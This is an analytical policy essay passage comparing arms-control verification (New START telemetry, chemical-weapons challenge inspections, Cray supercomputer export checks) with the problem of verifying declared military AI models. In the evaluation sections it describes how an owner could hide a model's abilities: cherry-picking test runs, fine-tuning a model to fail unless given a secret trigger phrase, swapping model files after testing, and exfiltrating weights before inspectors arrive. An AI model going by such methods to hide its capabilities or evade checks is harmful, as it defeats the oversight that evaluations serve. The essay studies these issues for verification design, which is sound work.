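When the two countries negotiated New START in 2009 and 2010, Russia strongly resisted sharing telemetry. It argued that the requirement had become unequal, because Russia was testing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. American negotiators insisted on some exchange. They were under pressure partly because some senators wanted the data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the treaty. The countries compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and dropping the general ban on encryption. Both sides again demonstrated their playback equipment, according to State Department slides from the treaty's early period.

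Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify New START. START had limited total throw-weight and assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, which test flights helped to establish. New START had no throw-weight limit and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each country declared these numbers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

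*New START* (2010), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the telemetry exchange "a symbolic gesture". It predicted that Russia would share data on its ageing missiles and encrypt the tests of its new ones, so the United States would understand Russian forces less and less. The complaint that Washington would know less about the threat seems right, since a missile able to carry ten warheads matters even if it currently carries four. The other complaint, that Washington would be less able to judge compliance, is weaker because the treaty sets no throw-weight limit for Russia to exceed.

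Events after the treaty's inspections and data exchanges broke down support Gates on compliance. Russia notified the United States on 28 February 2023 that it was suspending New START. On 1 June, as Inside Defense reported, the State Department said that the United States would not provide telemetry unilaterally, because Russia refused to meet in the commission that had to agree on the number of launches. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) confirms that no telemetry was exchanged in 2024 and states that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of that year. The department listed the missing inspections, data updates and notifications, but not the missing telemetry, as reasons the United States could not be sure.

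The way the exchange ended also reflects a weakness in its design. START automatically required a party to hand over tapes after a flight test, but New START required the parties to reach a new agreement every year, usually about launches from the previous calendar year. Either party could therefore stop the exchange by staying away from a meeting. The provision for sharing telemetry expired with the treaty in February 2026.

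### Four conditions

The telemetry exchange worked for four reasons. A state has to test a long-range missile before it can rely on it, and other states can detect the test. Physics limits what the testing state can hide in the data. The missiles in service are of the same type as the one tested.

AI developers also test their products. In these tests, called evaluations, they give a model a set of tasks and score its answers. The drone's declared model might be asked to identify vehicles in thousands of labelled photographs, and its score would be the proportion it identified correctly. To support the claim that the model is narrow, the owner might add tasks that a narrow model should fail, such as interpreting an order or planning an attack. The rival would then have to decide how much the results proved.

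Armed forces would be reckless to field a recognition model without trying it out, and a new weapon built around AI would need trials of the whole system. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argued that powerful autonomous weapons would probably require extensive testing under autonomous control, on a scale that would be difficult to conceal. This seems plausible for a swarm of aircraft, but less so for an undeclared general-purpose model, which might be a commercial product that millions of civilians have already tried. The operator would still want to check whether the model gave sound military advice, but could do so in an office, where the tests would be easier to conceal.

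A rival can't observe a private evaluation of an AI model from outside. A computer that processes thirty images a second can work through 100,000 photographs in under an hour, and satellites can't detect the work. The rival would see only the results the owner chose to hand over. If the owner had run the planning tasks under twenty different settings, it could submit the run in which the model did worst. Under New START, Russia could also influence which launches it shared data from, but the United States knew that the other launches had happened. With a private evaluation, the rival doesn't know how many results are missing.

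The difficulty disappears if the developer publishes the weights. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, evaluated the hacking abilities of two published models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about four to seven months behind leading closed models. However, a state is unlikely to publish a model that guides its weapons. Some general models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor something comparable to unencrypted telemetry. But the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

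Missile telemetry differs most from AI evaluation results in that physical laws constrain it. A missile's thrust, weight and acceleration are physically related, so an analyst who knows two of them can calculate the third. If a tester flew the missile with a light payload to make it look weak, the analyst could still use the engine's thrust and the amount of propellant to estimate how much more it could have lifted.

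An evaluation shows what a model did on certain tasks with certain instructions, not the most it can do. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, an industry body's summary of the institute's work, notes that "scaffolding" remains a key factor in advancing capabilities. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it, for example, use tools or divide a job into steps. A model that fails a planning task on its own may pass with scaffolding, and no formula predicts how much it will improve. The owner could also fine-tune the model to fail unless the input contains a secret phrase.

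A model that plans an attack during a test has shown that it can plan attacks. A model that doesn't may still have the ability, because the test may not have brought it out. This makes it hard for a rival to verify a declaration that a model is narrow, since the declaration is a claim about what the model cannot do.

The one partial substitute for physics is a program structure that limits what the program can output. Some image-recognition programs can output only a position in the image and one of a fixed set of labels, so they cannot write a plan, whatever their weights. An inspector would need to examine the program's structure to confirm this limit, because it cannot be determined from test scores.

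START's inspectors measured missiles, checked serial numbers and followed mobile missiles from the factory to their destruction, so a country could not easily test one design and deploy another. A substantially different missile would also have needed its own tests. An AI developer can test one model file and install another, or fine-tune the tested file the next day. Comparing hashes would show whether the file on a drone was the tested one, if inspectors could trust the computer that calculated them. The same file might also have tools or instructions on the drone that it never had in the test.

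### Joint tests and sealed records

The two sides could run the evaluation together, much as American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. The rival would bring its own tasks, choose among them on the day and watch the model attempt them, so the owner could no longer select the most convenient result. The rival could also vary the instructions and add scaffolding to look for abilities that a simple test would miss.

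Joint tests would also support a limited statistical claim. If the rival drew 300 planning tasks at random from a large collection and the model failed them all, the rival could be fairly confident that the model's true success rate on that collection was below 1 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing every task. The result would help rule out an ordinary general model, which should solve many of the tasks, but would do little to rule out a model that reveals its planning ability only when given a secret phrase, because a random sample would never contain the phrase.

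Joint tests can also reveal military weaknesses. A rival who watched the drone's model classify photographs would learn which vehicles it missed and could camouflage its own vehicles to exploit this. The parties could use photographs of obsolete vehicles, or look only at the tasks the model was supposed to fail. So far, governments have mostly cooperated on evaluation with friendly governments. In May 2026, for instance, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on evaluation methods and share research findings, but neither government was checking whether the other was cheating.

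For a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets without a human decision, Gubrud and Altmann instead suggested checking how states used the weapons. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, since turning one on might take only a software switch.

Under one proposed scheme, the control console would save a record each time an operator ordered an attack. The record could include the images the operator saw, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", with hardware and software open to all parties, would store only the time and a hash of the record, so that any later change to the record could be detected. A second box on the weapon would log when it fired and receive the console's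 hash. If the order came before the shot and the hash appeared in both boxes, the shot could have resulted from a human command.

Inspectors would periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attacks. If evidence later suggested that a weapon had acted alone, the treaty's organisation could ask the state for the record of that attack and check it against its hash.

A model's owner could share evaluation data in the same way. After each test, it would seal the full log, including the tasks, the answers and the hash of the model file, and give the rival the log's hash. Months later, the rival could ask to open certain logs. This would improve on New START's exchange in one respect, because the owner would commit to the data before knowing which tests the rival would pick.

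A seal shows only that a log has not changed since the owner sealed it. The log may have been false from the start, and the owner may not have sealed the most revealing test. Missile monitors were better placed because they had seen the launch, so they knew a tape was due, and they held recordings to compare it with. The nearest equivalent for a sealed log would be to rerun the declared file on the same inputs. The answers should match those in the log apart from small rounding differences, and a larger mismatch would suggest that a different model had produced the log.

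This check could help show whether the drone still runs its declared model. If the drone sealed its camera images and the model's outputs on every flight, the rival could ask for the records of one flight and have the declared file process the same images. An update loaded after the last inspection would probably produce some different outputs. The owner would risk showing the rival what the drone had been watching, but could offer an old flight or have a neutral body do the comparison.

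None of this would cover a general-purpose model on a laptop that has no glass box. To detect concealed programmes, Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, relied on national intelligence, which they expected to reveal any activity large enough to pose a strategic threat, but the use of one laptop is not activity on that scale. Even for registered weapons, the organisation they proposed would ask for a record only when it had sufficient evidence to support a suspicion, and they did not say how much would be sufficient.

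## Inspection on suspicion: challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scheduled inspections cover only what has been declared, so they would miss a laptop holding an undeclared model. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the same problem with hidden chemical plants through challenge inspections. A member state that suspects a violation can request a short-notice inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. No member appears to have requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997, so the precedent consists of a detailed procedure, some rehearsals and governments' decisions not to use it.

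The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of their inspections are routine visits to declared plants and stores, to check that members' declarations are correct. The budget for 2027 includes 241 routine industry inspections, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The OPCW can also investigate a reported chemical attack by interviewing survivors and collecting samples and medical records. A challenge inspection starts from a suspected site, which may be undeclared and have no victims, so it is the Convention's main tool for checking that declarations are complete.

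A suspicious state can also use gentler clarification procedures, which Trapp (2019) describes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It can question the suspected state directly, or ask the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, to obtain an answer or set up a group of experts. The suspected state has ten days to reply. The Convention encourages members to try these procedures first, but they may demand an inspection without doing so.

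### The procedure by the clock

A state sends its inspection request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's director-general. *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a section of the Convention's verification annex, requires the request to state the host country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule that the host may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can follow, but the host must learn it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

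The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Blocking it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so the inspection goes ahead if any 11 members don't vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and neither may have a citizen on the inspection team. The accuser can send an observer if the accused agrees.

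For an undeclared site, the deadlines run from the moment the team reaches the point of entry.

| Deadline | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host has received the location |
| 12 hours after | The host has begun recording the vehicles that leave |
| 24 hours after | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors have reached the perimeter and can watch the exits |
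| 108 hours after | The host has given access inside the requested perimeter |

The two sides spend much of this time negotiating the inspection perimeter. The accuser draws a perimeter that runs at least ten metres outside any building and does not cut through existing security fences. The host may propose a larger perimeter that encloses the first, which keeps the inspectors further from the buildings. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host gains distance and time by refusing to agree, but it must still admit the team to the area the accuser originally marked.

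Meanwhile, the inspectors monitor the exits. They can log, photograph and film departing traffic, and inspect it subject to the host's right to protect secrets. They have no right to search people, vehicles entering the site or private cars leaving it. These rules suit chemical weapons, because moving a production line or a few hundred shells would take lorries. The team can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, so it may find traces of a chemical before entering the site.

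Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Its final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The report covers the team's factual findings and how well the host cooperated, but the Council judges whether the host broke the Convention. Like most of the Council's substantive decisions, that judgment needs a two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes. Fourteen members friendly to the accused state could therefore block it, although it is hard for such members to prevent the inspection itself.

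### What the host may cover

In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere, with no right for the host country to refuse. By 1991 it had become more worried about protecting its own secrets and backed weaker rules. The compromise was managed access, under which the host and the inspectors negotiate how far the inspectors may go in each place and what they may do there.

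Part X lists the protections available to the host. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment, including computers and electronics. It can also log computers off and switch off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's lists or their breakdown products. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

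In return, the host must allow as much access as it can, given any constitutional limits on searches. It may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it may not cite national security to hide a violation. If it restricts access to something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion by other means.

Suppose the accuser believes a hangar contains nerve-agent shells, and the host has a secret radar there. The host could cover the radar, then lift a corner of the cover to show there are no shells underneath. It could also let the inspectors look in from the doorway or test a wipe sample from the floor. These methods would let the inspectors check for shells without learning how the radar works. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

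Britain tested such methods in trial challenge inspections at its own military sites around 1990, while the Convention was still under negotiation. The OPCW and several member states have held exercises since. Such exercises can show that the timetable is workable and that a base can protect its secrets. They show much less about how a government would behave if it had something to hide, because the host of an exercise wants it to succeed.

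### Why nobody has asked

Governments have had occasions to use the procedure. In November 2018, the American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, accused Iran of failing to declare a production facility and a transfer of chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, and said the United States suspected more recent work on incapacitating chemicals. The United States did not then request a challenge inspection. Such an inspection was poorly suited to some of the charges, since a visit to a building could have revealed little about a shipment made thirty years earlier.

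The procedure also carries risks for the accuser. The accused can retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser, and a state with many secret bases has more to lose if both sides are inspected. The accuser also has to supply information supporting its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services got it. The greatest risk may be an inconclusive result. The host could have 120 hours between learning the location and opening the site, and if inspectors then find nothing, the host will present their report as proof of its innocence.

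Inspectors were already in Syria, and a formal challenge would have added little to their powers. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under heavy pressure, and a special decision of the Executive Council let the OPCW inspect any site that a member state linked to the Syrian programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted.

Inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). According to SIPRI, the declared programme was thought to be gone by 2016, and member states then tried for years, without success, to bring Syria into compliance. They suspended some of its rights in the OPCW in April 2021. The situation changed after Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government promised full cooperation. The Executive Council restored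 Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

The Syrian case shows that a correct declaration can be far from complete. The OPCW destroyed what Syria had declared, yet more than a decade later it was still working on munitions there. The case also shows that broad legal access is not enough against a government that deceives inspectors and has powerful allies. Trapp judges that the OPCW managed compliance problems well until Syria's war, when geopolitical rivalries polarised its governing bodies.

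### Sudan in 2026

Sudan, whose army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, is the current test. France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024. Witnesses told a team of former OPCW officials that around 20 refinery workers had developed acute breathing problems. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the team interviewed eight people in Nairobi and found their accounts credible, but could not establish which substance was involved or conclude that it was a weapon. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, and under the Convention's general purpose criterion it is a weapon only when intended for a prohibited purpose.

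The United States has accused Sudan of using chemical weapons since January 2025, when it imposed sanctions on the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, without publishing evidence. After the United States made a formal finding that April, Sudan denied the charge and complained that it had not been raised through the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. The two governments talked directly for a time, which Britain welcomed in its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

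The United States then took the matter to the Council in March, asking Sudan in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) to declare any chemical munitions and production facilities and let the OPCW verify their destruction. It did not ask for a challenge inspection. In July Sudan circulated an interim report from its own national committee, which had found no evidence of chemical weapons at the places it examined. According to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026), the American ambassador replied that a domestic committee was no substitute for independent verification and called for "unhindered, transparent access". Sudan said it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground and received no answer. It also said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons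 Allegations* (2026).

A challenge inspection would have tested that offer. It would probably have been a poor way to investigate the 2024 attacks, since chlorine disperses quickly and the best remaining evidence may be the refinery clinic's medical records. But in September 2026 The Washington Post reported on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to two sites linked to making and testing them. Challenge inspections were designed for allegations that name specific places. Experts consulted by the newspaper found the material credible but said that settling the matter would require access to sites and witnesses. Human Rights Watch has called on all members of the Convention to support a challenge inspection, according to The New York Sun's *Sudanese Forces Return to Khartoum Despite Crossing Red Line*.

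Members had gone less far by late November. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told their annual conference that some states had sought clarification under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to look into the reports. This account comes from Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state outlet. Sudan's delegation again pointed to its national committee, according to *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), from SUNA, Sudan's state news agency. The conference also approved new African members for the Executive Council from May 2027, and Sudan was not among them.

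A lack of money might have hindered a request at that moment. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that Dallafior told staff operational activities would pause in December. Before making a request, a state may ask the director-general whether the OPCW can act on it immediately, and during a pause the answer might be no. By not paying in full, the United States was weakening the organisation that would need access to Sudan, even though it was the government pressing hardest for that access.

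### Whether an unused right deters

Defenders of the procedure can argue that its value lies in deterring violations, even when nobody requests an inspection. A government planning a secret plant has to allow for a team arriving on 12 hours' notice, so it may have to make the plant smaller or easy to dismantle, or give up the idea. UNIDIR's argument that even weak verification can deter violations applies here.

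A state considering a violation can see that no government has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, which may weaken the deterrent. Syria's conduct suggests that a determined government will risk much more inspection than this. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks. Challenge inspections may still deter some violations, particularly at large plants that would be hard to clear in five days. But any states that were deterred look the same as states that never wanted chemical weapons, so the record cannot show how many there are.

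### A challenge inspection at a drone base

Suppose an AI agreement adopted the same rules, and one state suspected that a rival's drone base was using an undeclared general-purpose model to plan attacks. If the state requested an inspection and the request went through, the rival would learn the location 12 hours before the inspectors landed.

A 10-gigabit-per-second data line could carry a one-terabyte file of weights out of the base in about 13 minutes. The host could send more than 50 such files before the inspectors reached the country. To avoid a suspicious burst of traffic, it could spread one file over the full 120 hours. That would take only about 18.5 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-quality video stream, and a drone base may handle many of those. A smaller model could leave on a memory card in someone's pocket, which the inspectors would have no right to search.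 If another copy exists elsewhere, the host can delete the one at the base.

Chemical inspectors can sometimes find traces of a weapon after it is gone, because nerve agents leave breakdown products in soil and drains. A computer may keep logs of the programs it has run, but the host controls the logs and can erase them. Inspectors also have no equivalent of a soil sample taken outside the site's fence.

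The procedure would work better against hardware. The largest models generally need servers, even when heavily compressed, and servers need power and cooling. Removing many of them would take vehicles that inspectors could stop. A challenge inspection might therefore find an unexplained room of powerful computers, or catch the host moving them. It could not show what the computers had been used for, since the same machines can process maps or maintenance records. It would also miss a general model that runs in a distant data centre and is used from the base over an ordinary connection.

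Managed access causes the most trouble. Inspectors at a chemical site usually lose little when the host logs off a computer, because the computer is incidental to the suspicion, but at the drone base the computer is what they came to examine. Even if a treaty protected only secrets unrelated to forbidden models, as the Convention protects only those unrelated to chemical weapons, the suspected file might be on the same drive as target lists and radio codes. The host would then have a real reason to keep the drive closed, whether or not it was cheating.

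A host that limited access to its computers would find it very hard to meet its duty to answer the suspicion by other means. Inspectors can confirm that there are no shells under a cover by lifting a corner, but a folder opened on a screen shows only what the host's software is set to display. Random selection would help a little. If inspectors could fully examine 10 of 100 computers, they would have a 10 per cent chance of picking the only one with the hidden model. They would still need a way to examine each machine without reading its other contents.

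### The rules that would have to change

Exit monitoring would have to cover data lines and portable storage as well as vehicles. Recording how much data left the base, without reading it, would make a quick transfer noticeable, but not a slow one. Searching everyone's pockets and phones would close another route, but would mean treating everyone stationed there as a suspect.

From the moment of notice, the host would also have to be banned from deleting files, updating models or moving drives, so that evidence is preserved. Inspectors would not arrive for at least 12 hours, and until then only the host's own records could show whether it had complied. Recorders installed in advance could cover those hours, but only at sites the parties had already agreed to monitor, not at the undeclared sites that challenge inspections are meant to reach.

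Fast inspections could achieve more at the declared drone base. The agreement could let inspectors choose particular aircraft and require the owner to ground them at once, with radio links off and software untouched. Inspectors would have to give less notice than the owner needs to reload the declared model, which may take only minutes. That seems possible only if inspectors live nearby, as American inspectors did for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left.

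The right to log off computers would be the hardest rule to rewrite. The parties would have to replace it, for the machines under suspicion, with a duty to leave them running and allow an agreed test that returns a limited answer. The Convention's limit on sample analysis is a modest precedent, because inspectors can learn whether a listed chemical is present without learning everything else about the sample. But inspectors have no comparable list of what to look for in a general-purpose model, and they would have to run their test on a computer that belongs to the suspected party.

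### Letting anomalies trigger inspections

Even a better procedure would achieve little if governments never invoked it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes removing the need for an accuser. The study, from a two-day research event, uses Uppsala University's treaty data to compare who carries out inspections across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

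In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and 4.9 per cent of mechanisms relied on inspectors from an institution. In treaties with many members, 47.4 per cent of mechanisms did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections and the greater credibility of a neutral body's findings. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. The ten clauses protecting national technical means from interference and the seven bans on concealment were all in two-party treaties.

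These figures show how states designed their treaties, but not which designs caught violations. The contrast also rests on few cases, since 4.9 per cent of at most 99 mechanisms is fewer than five. Because the drone case concerns two rivals, the historical pattern points towards mutual inspection. A treaty open to all states would more likely need its own inspectorate, which could be hard to recruit. According to the study, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

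For such a treaty, the study proposes continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspections as a backup. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The stated reason for making this automatic is that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, but the study gives no data for this.

Sudan fits the explanation badly. The United States openly accused and punished Sudan for almost two years, but did not request an inspection in its published statements. Under the Convention's voting rule, a patron would have needed 31 votes to block one. Governments have made plenty of accusations but have not taken the risk of requesting an inspection. An automatic trigger would address that reluctance more directly than it would address the problem the study describes. No government would have to stake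 its reputation on the result, and the host would have less reason to retaliate against any particular state. The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for special inspections on its own initiative, which also removes the need for an accusing state but leaves the decision to officials.

An automatic trigger would need a threshold, however, and false alarms could overwhelm inspectors. Suppose monitors check 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flag a normal site once in every thousand checks. They would raise about 365 false alarms a year, more than the OPCW's 241 routine industry inspections. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make it easier to avoid detection by running a forbidden job slowly or dividing it between sites.

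The parties would also have to agree on the threshold in advance, which could prove as hard as agreeing on an inspection quota was in the test ban talks of 1962 and 1963. The 337-facility monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty inspired part of the Uppsala proposal. Its sensors report automatically, but an on-site inspection still needs a request from a member state and the votes of 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's council. The treaty has not entered into force, so this procedure is also untested.

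The more basic obstacle in the drone case is that copying a finished model to a base, or running a small one on a laptop, produces nothing that a network of power meters would detect. Evidence of an undeclared model would more likely come from an intercepted message or a defector. An intelligence service would hold that evidence, and its government would have to decide whether to reveal enough of it to justify an inspection.

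## Checking how exports are used: from supercomputers to AI chips

A government that suspects a rival of using an undeclared model may have little evidence beyond an intercepted message. If the rival bought its computers abroad, the country that sold them has another way to find out, because governments often allow sensitive exports only if the buyer makes promises about their use and accepts visits to check. The United States began imposing such conditions on supercomputer exports in the 1980s, and they are the closest precedent for policing how a general-purpose computer is used.

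### Promises and visits

Exporting governments mainly use three checks. An end-user statement is the buyer's signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what. It is only a promise, but a buyer that breaks it is easier to punish. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the buyer before the goods ship. They can find out whether the company exists and has a plausible need for the goods, but not what it will do with them. In a post-shipment verification, officials visit after delivery to see whether the goods are there and seem to be used as declared. Officials call both kinds of visit end-use checks.

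The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's checks on exported dual-use goods. The department's Office of Inspector General describes the steps in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). An analyst picks a risky shipment and notifies the buyer or its government. An officer then visits and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the item as the rules require, and "unfavorable" means that there are signs of a violation, such as resale. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer has disappeared or refuses to let the officer in.

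These visits have a different legal basis from treaty inspections. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree in advance to admit inspectors under the same rules. An exporting country has no such right, so its officials need the consent of the buyer's government. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that even Britain, France and Germany were refusing to let American officials make post-shipment visits and did the checks themselves. The exporter's main leverage is that it can refuse to supply the buyer again, which matters only while the buyer needs more. Most of these checks rest on the exporter's own law, though states have occasionally written them into an agreement, as they did with the procurement channel for Iran's nuclear purchases. The checks also cover only what the exporter sold, not what the buyer builds for itself.

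### A supercomputer for the monsoon

Cray Research, an American company, introduced its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s. They were useful for forecasting weather and designing nuclear weapons. Japan had learned to build them by the early 1980s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed on safeguards for sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. The computers were few and large, and buyers needed long-term help from the manufacturer, so it was hard to acquire or use one in secret.

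India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that talks were deadlocked for a year because the United States wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986, observers widely believed that Washington had dropped both demands. The United States also limited which model India could buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India settled in October 1987 for the single-processor XMP-14 instead of the dual-processor XMP-24. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the two models used identical processors.

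The Cray went into service at a weather centre in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that it remained under direct American security until 1994, so some on-site control must have survived the negotiations. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray officials cited this as evidence that the safeguards worked. The safeguards did stop people who openly asked to break the rules, but an approved user with a disguised weapons program would have been much harder to stop.

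Other buyers accepted similar restrictions. According to Tech Monitor, the Hong Kong Observatory had to keep its Cray under camera surveillance around the clock and admit only a few cleared officers. One of its own senior forecasters was barred.

The Bureau of Industry and Security later published a standard version of these conditions in its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer's security staff had to approve every user, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence. The buyer needed American permission to upgrade the computer or let anyone run programs on it remotely. It also had to keep usage logs for at least two years and admit American officials at short notice to check them and analyse its programs.

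An inspector of AI models might want much the same powers, but the US government made little use of them. GAO described similar conditions in 1998, and Commerce officials told its auditors that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. The officials saw monitoring as ultimately the exporter's responsibility, although an exporter has little reason to look for misuse by a good customer.

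A second Indian purchase fell through in December 1992, when India withdrew after US officials had spent two years arguing over how to keep the machine out of weapons work. Cray had built the $10 million computer for an institute in Bangalore, Stuart Auerbach reported in a 1993 article reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). India had meanwhile developed its own supercomputer, the Param, for about the same sum by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers, and could use it in its nuclear programme without restriction.

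Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control campaigned against such sales, thought India's having to build its own machine proved the policy right. This view has some support, because an engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting program to the Param told Martin and Raghuram that it ran unreliably there. But by then the engineer worked for Cray's new owner, and the head of the Param programme disputed the account.

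### The law of 1997

In 1996 the United States loosened its controls. An American company could now sell a civilian buyer in Russia or China a computer rated at up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence. The company had to judge for itself whether the buyer was civilian.

The following January, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, according to Diamond (1997) in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that, after two years of talks, Russia agreed to move 16 IBM computers from the weapons laboratory to a commercial computing centre in the same town.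 Investigators also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, and China returned it.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to some 50 countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year. American companies exported 390 such computers, and officials checked 104. They checked one of the 191 sent to China and about half of those sent elsewhere. China had not allowed any visits before June 1998, when the two governments reached a non-binding arrangement, and it still refused visits to computers shipped earlier. Another 82 were shipped after the arrangement without the Chinese end-user certificate it required.

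All 104 completed checks were favourable, while one still open had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. But the favourable results did not show what the computers had been calculating. Inspectors recorded each computer's serial number and location, asked who could use it remotely, and looked for upgrades. They also considered whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, which was a sensible way to look for a secret user. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Experts could have examined a computer's internal data, but this would have been expensive and intrusive.

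Wider access made it harder to check how a supercomputer was used. When Cray wanted to sell one for Israeli universities to share, the company argued that weapons designers would not risk exposing their secrets on an open network. An American official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". The Energy Department still preferred the shared Cray because it thought weapons work would be less likely to be discovered on smaller computers inside the universities.

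### How ordinary chips overtook the limits

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000, almost a thousand times as high. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the government had kept the 1992 limit, it would have required licences for office computers at least 30 times as fast as the supercomputers it first set out to control.

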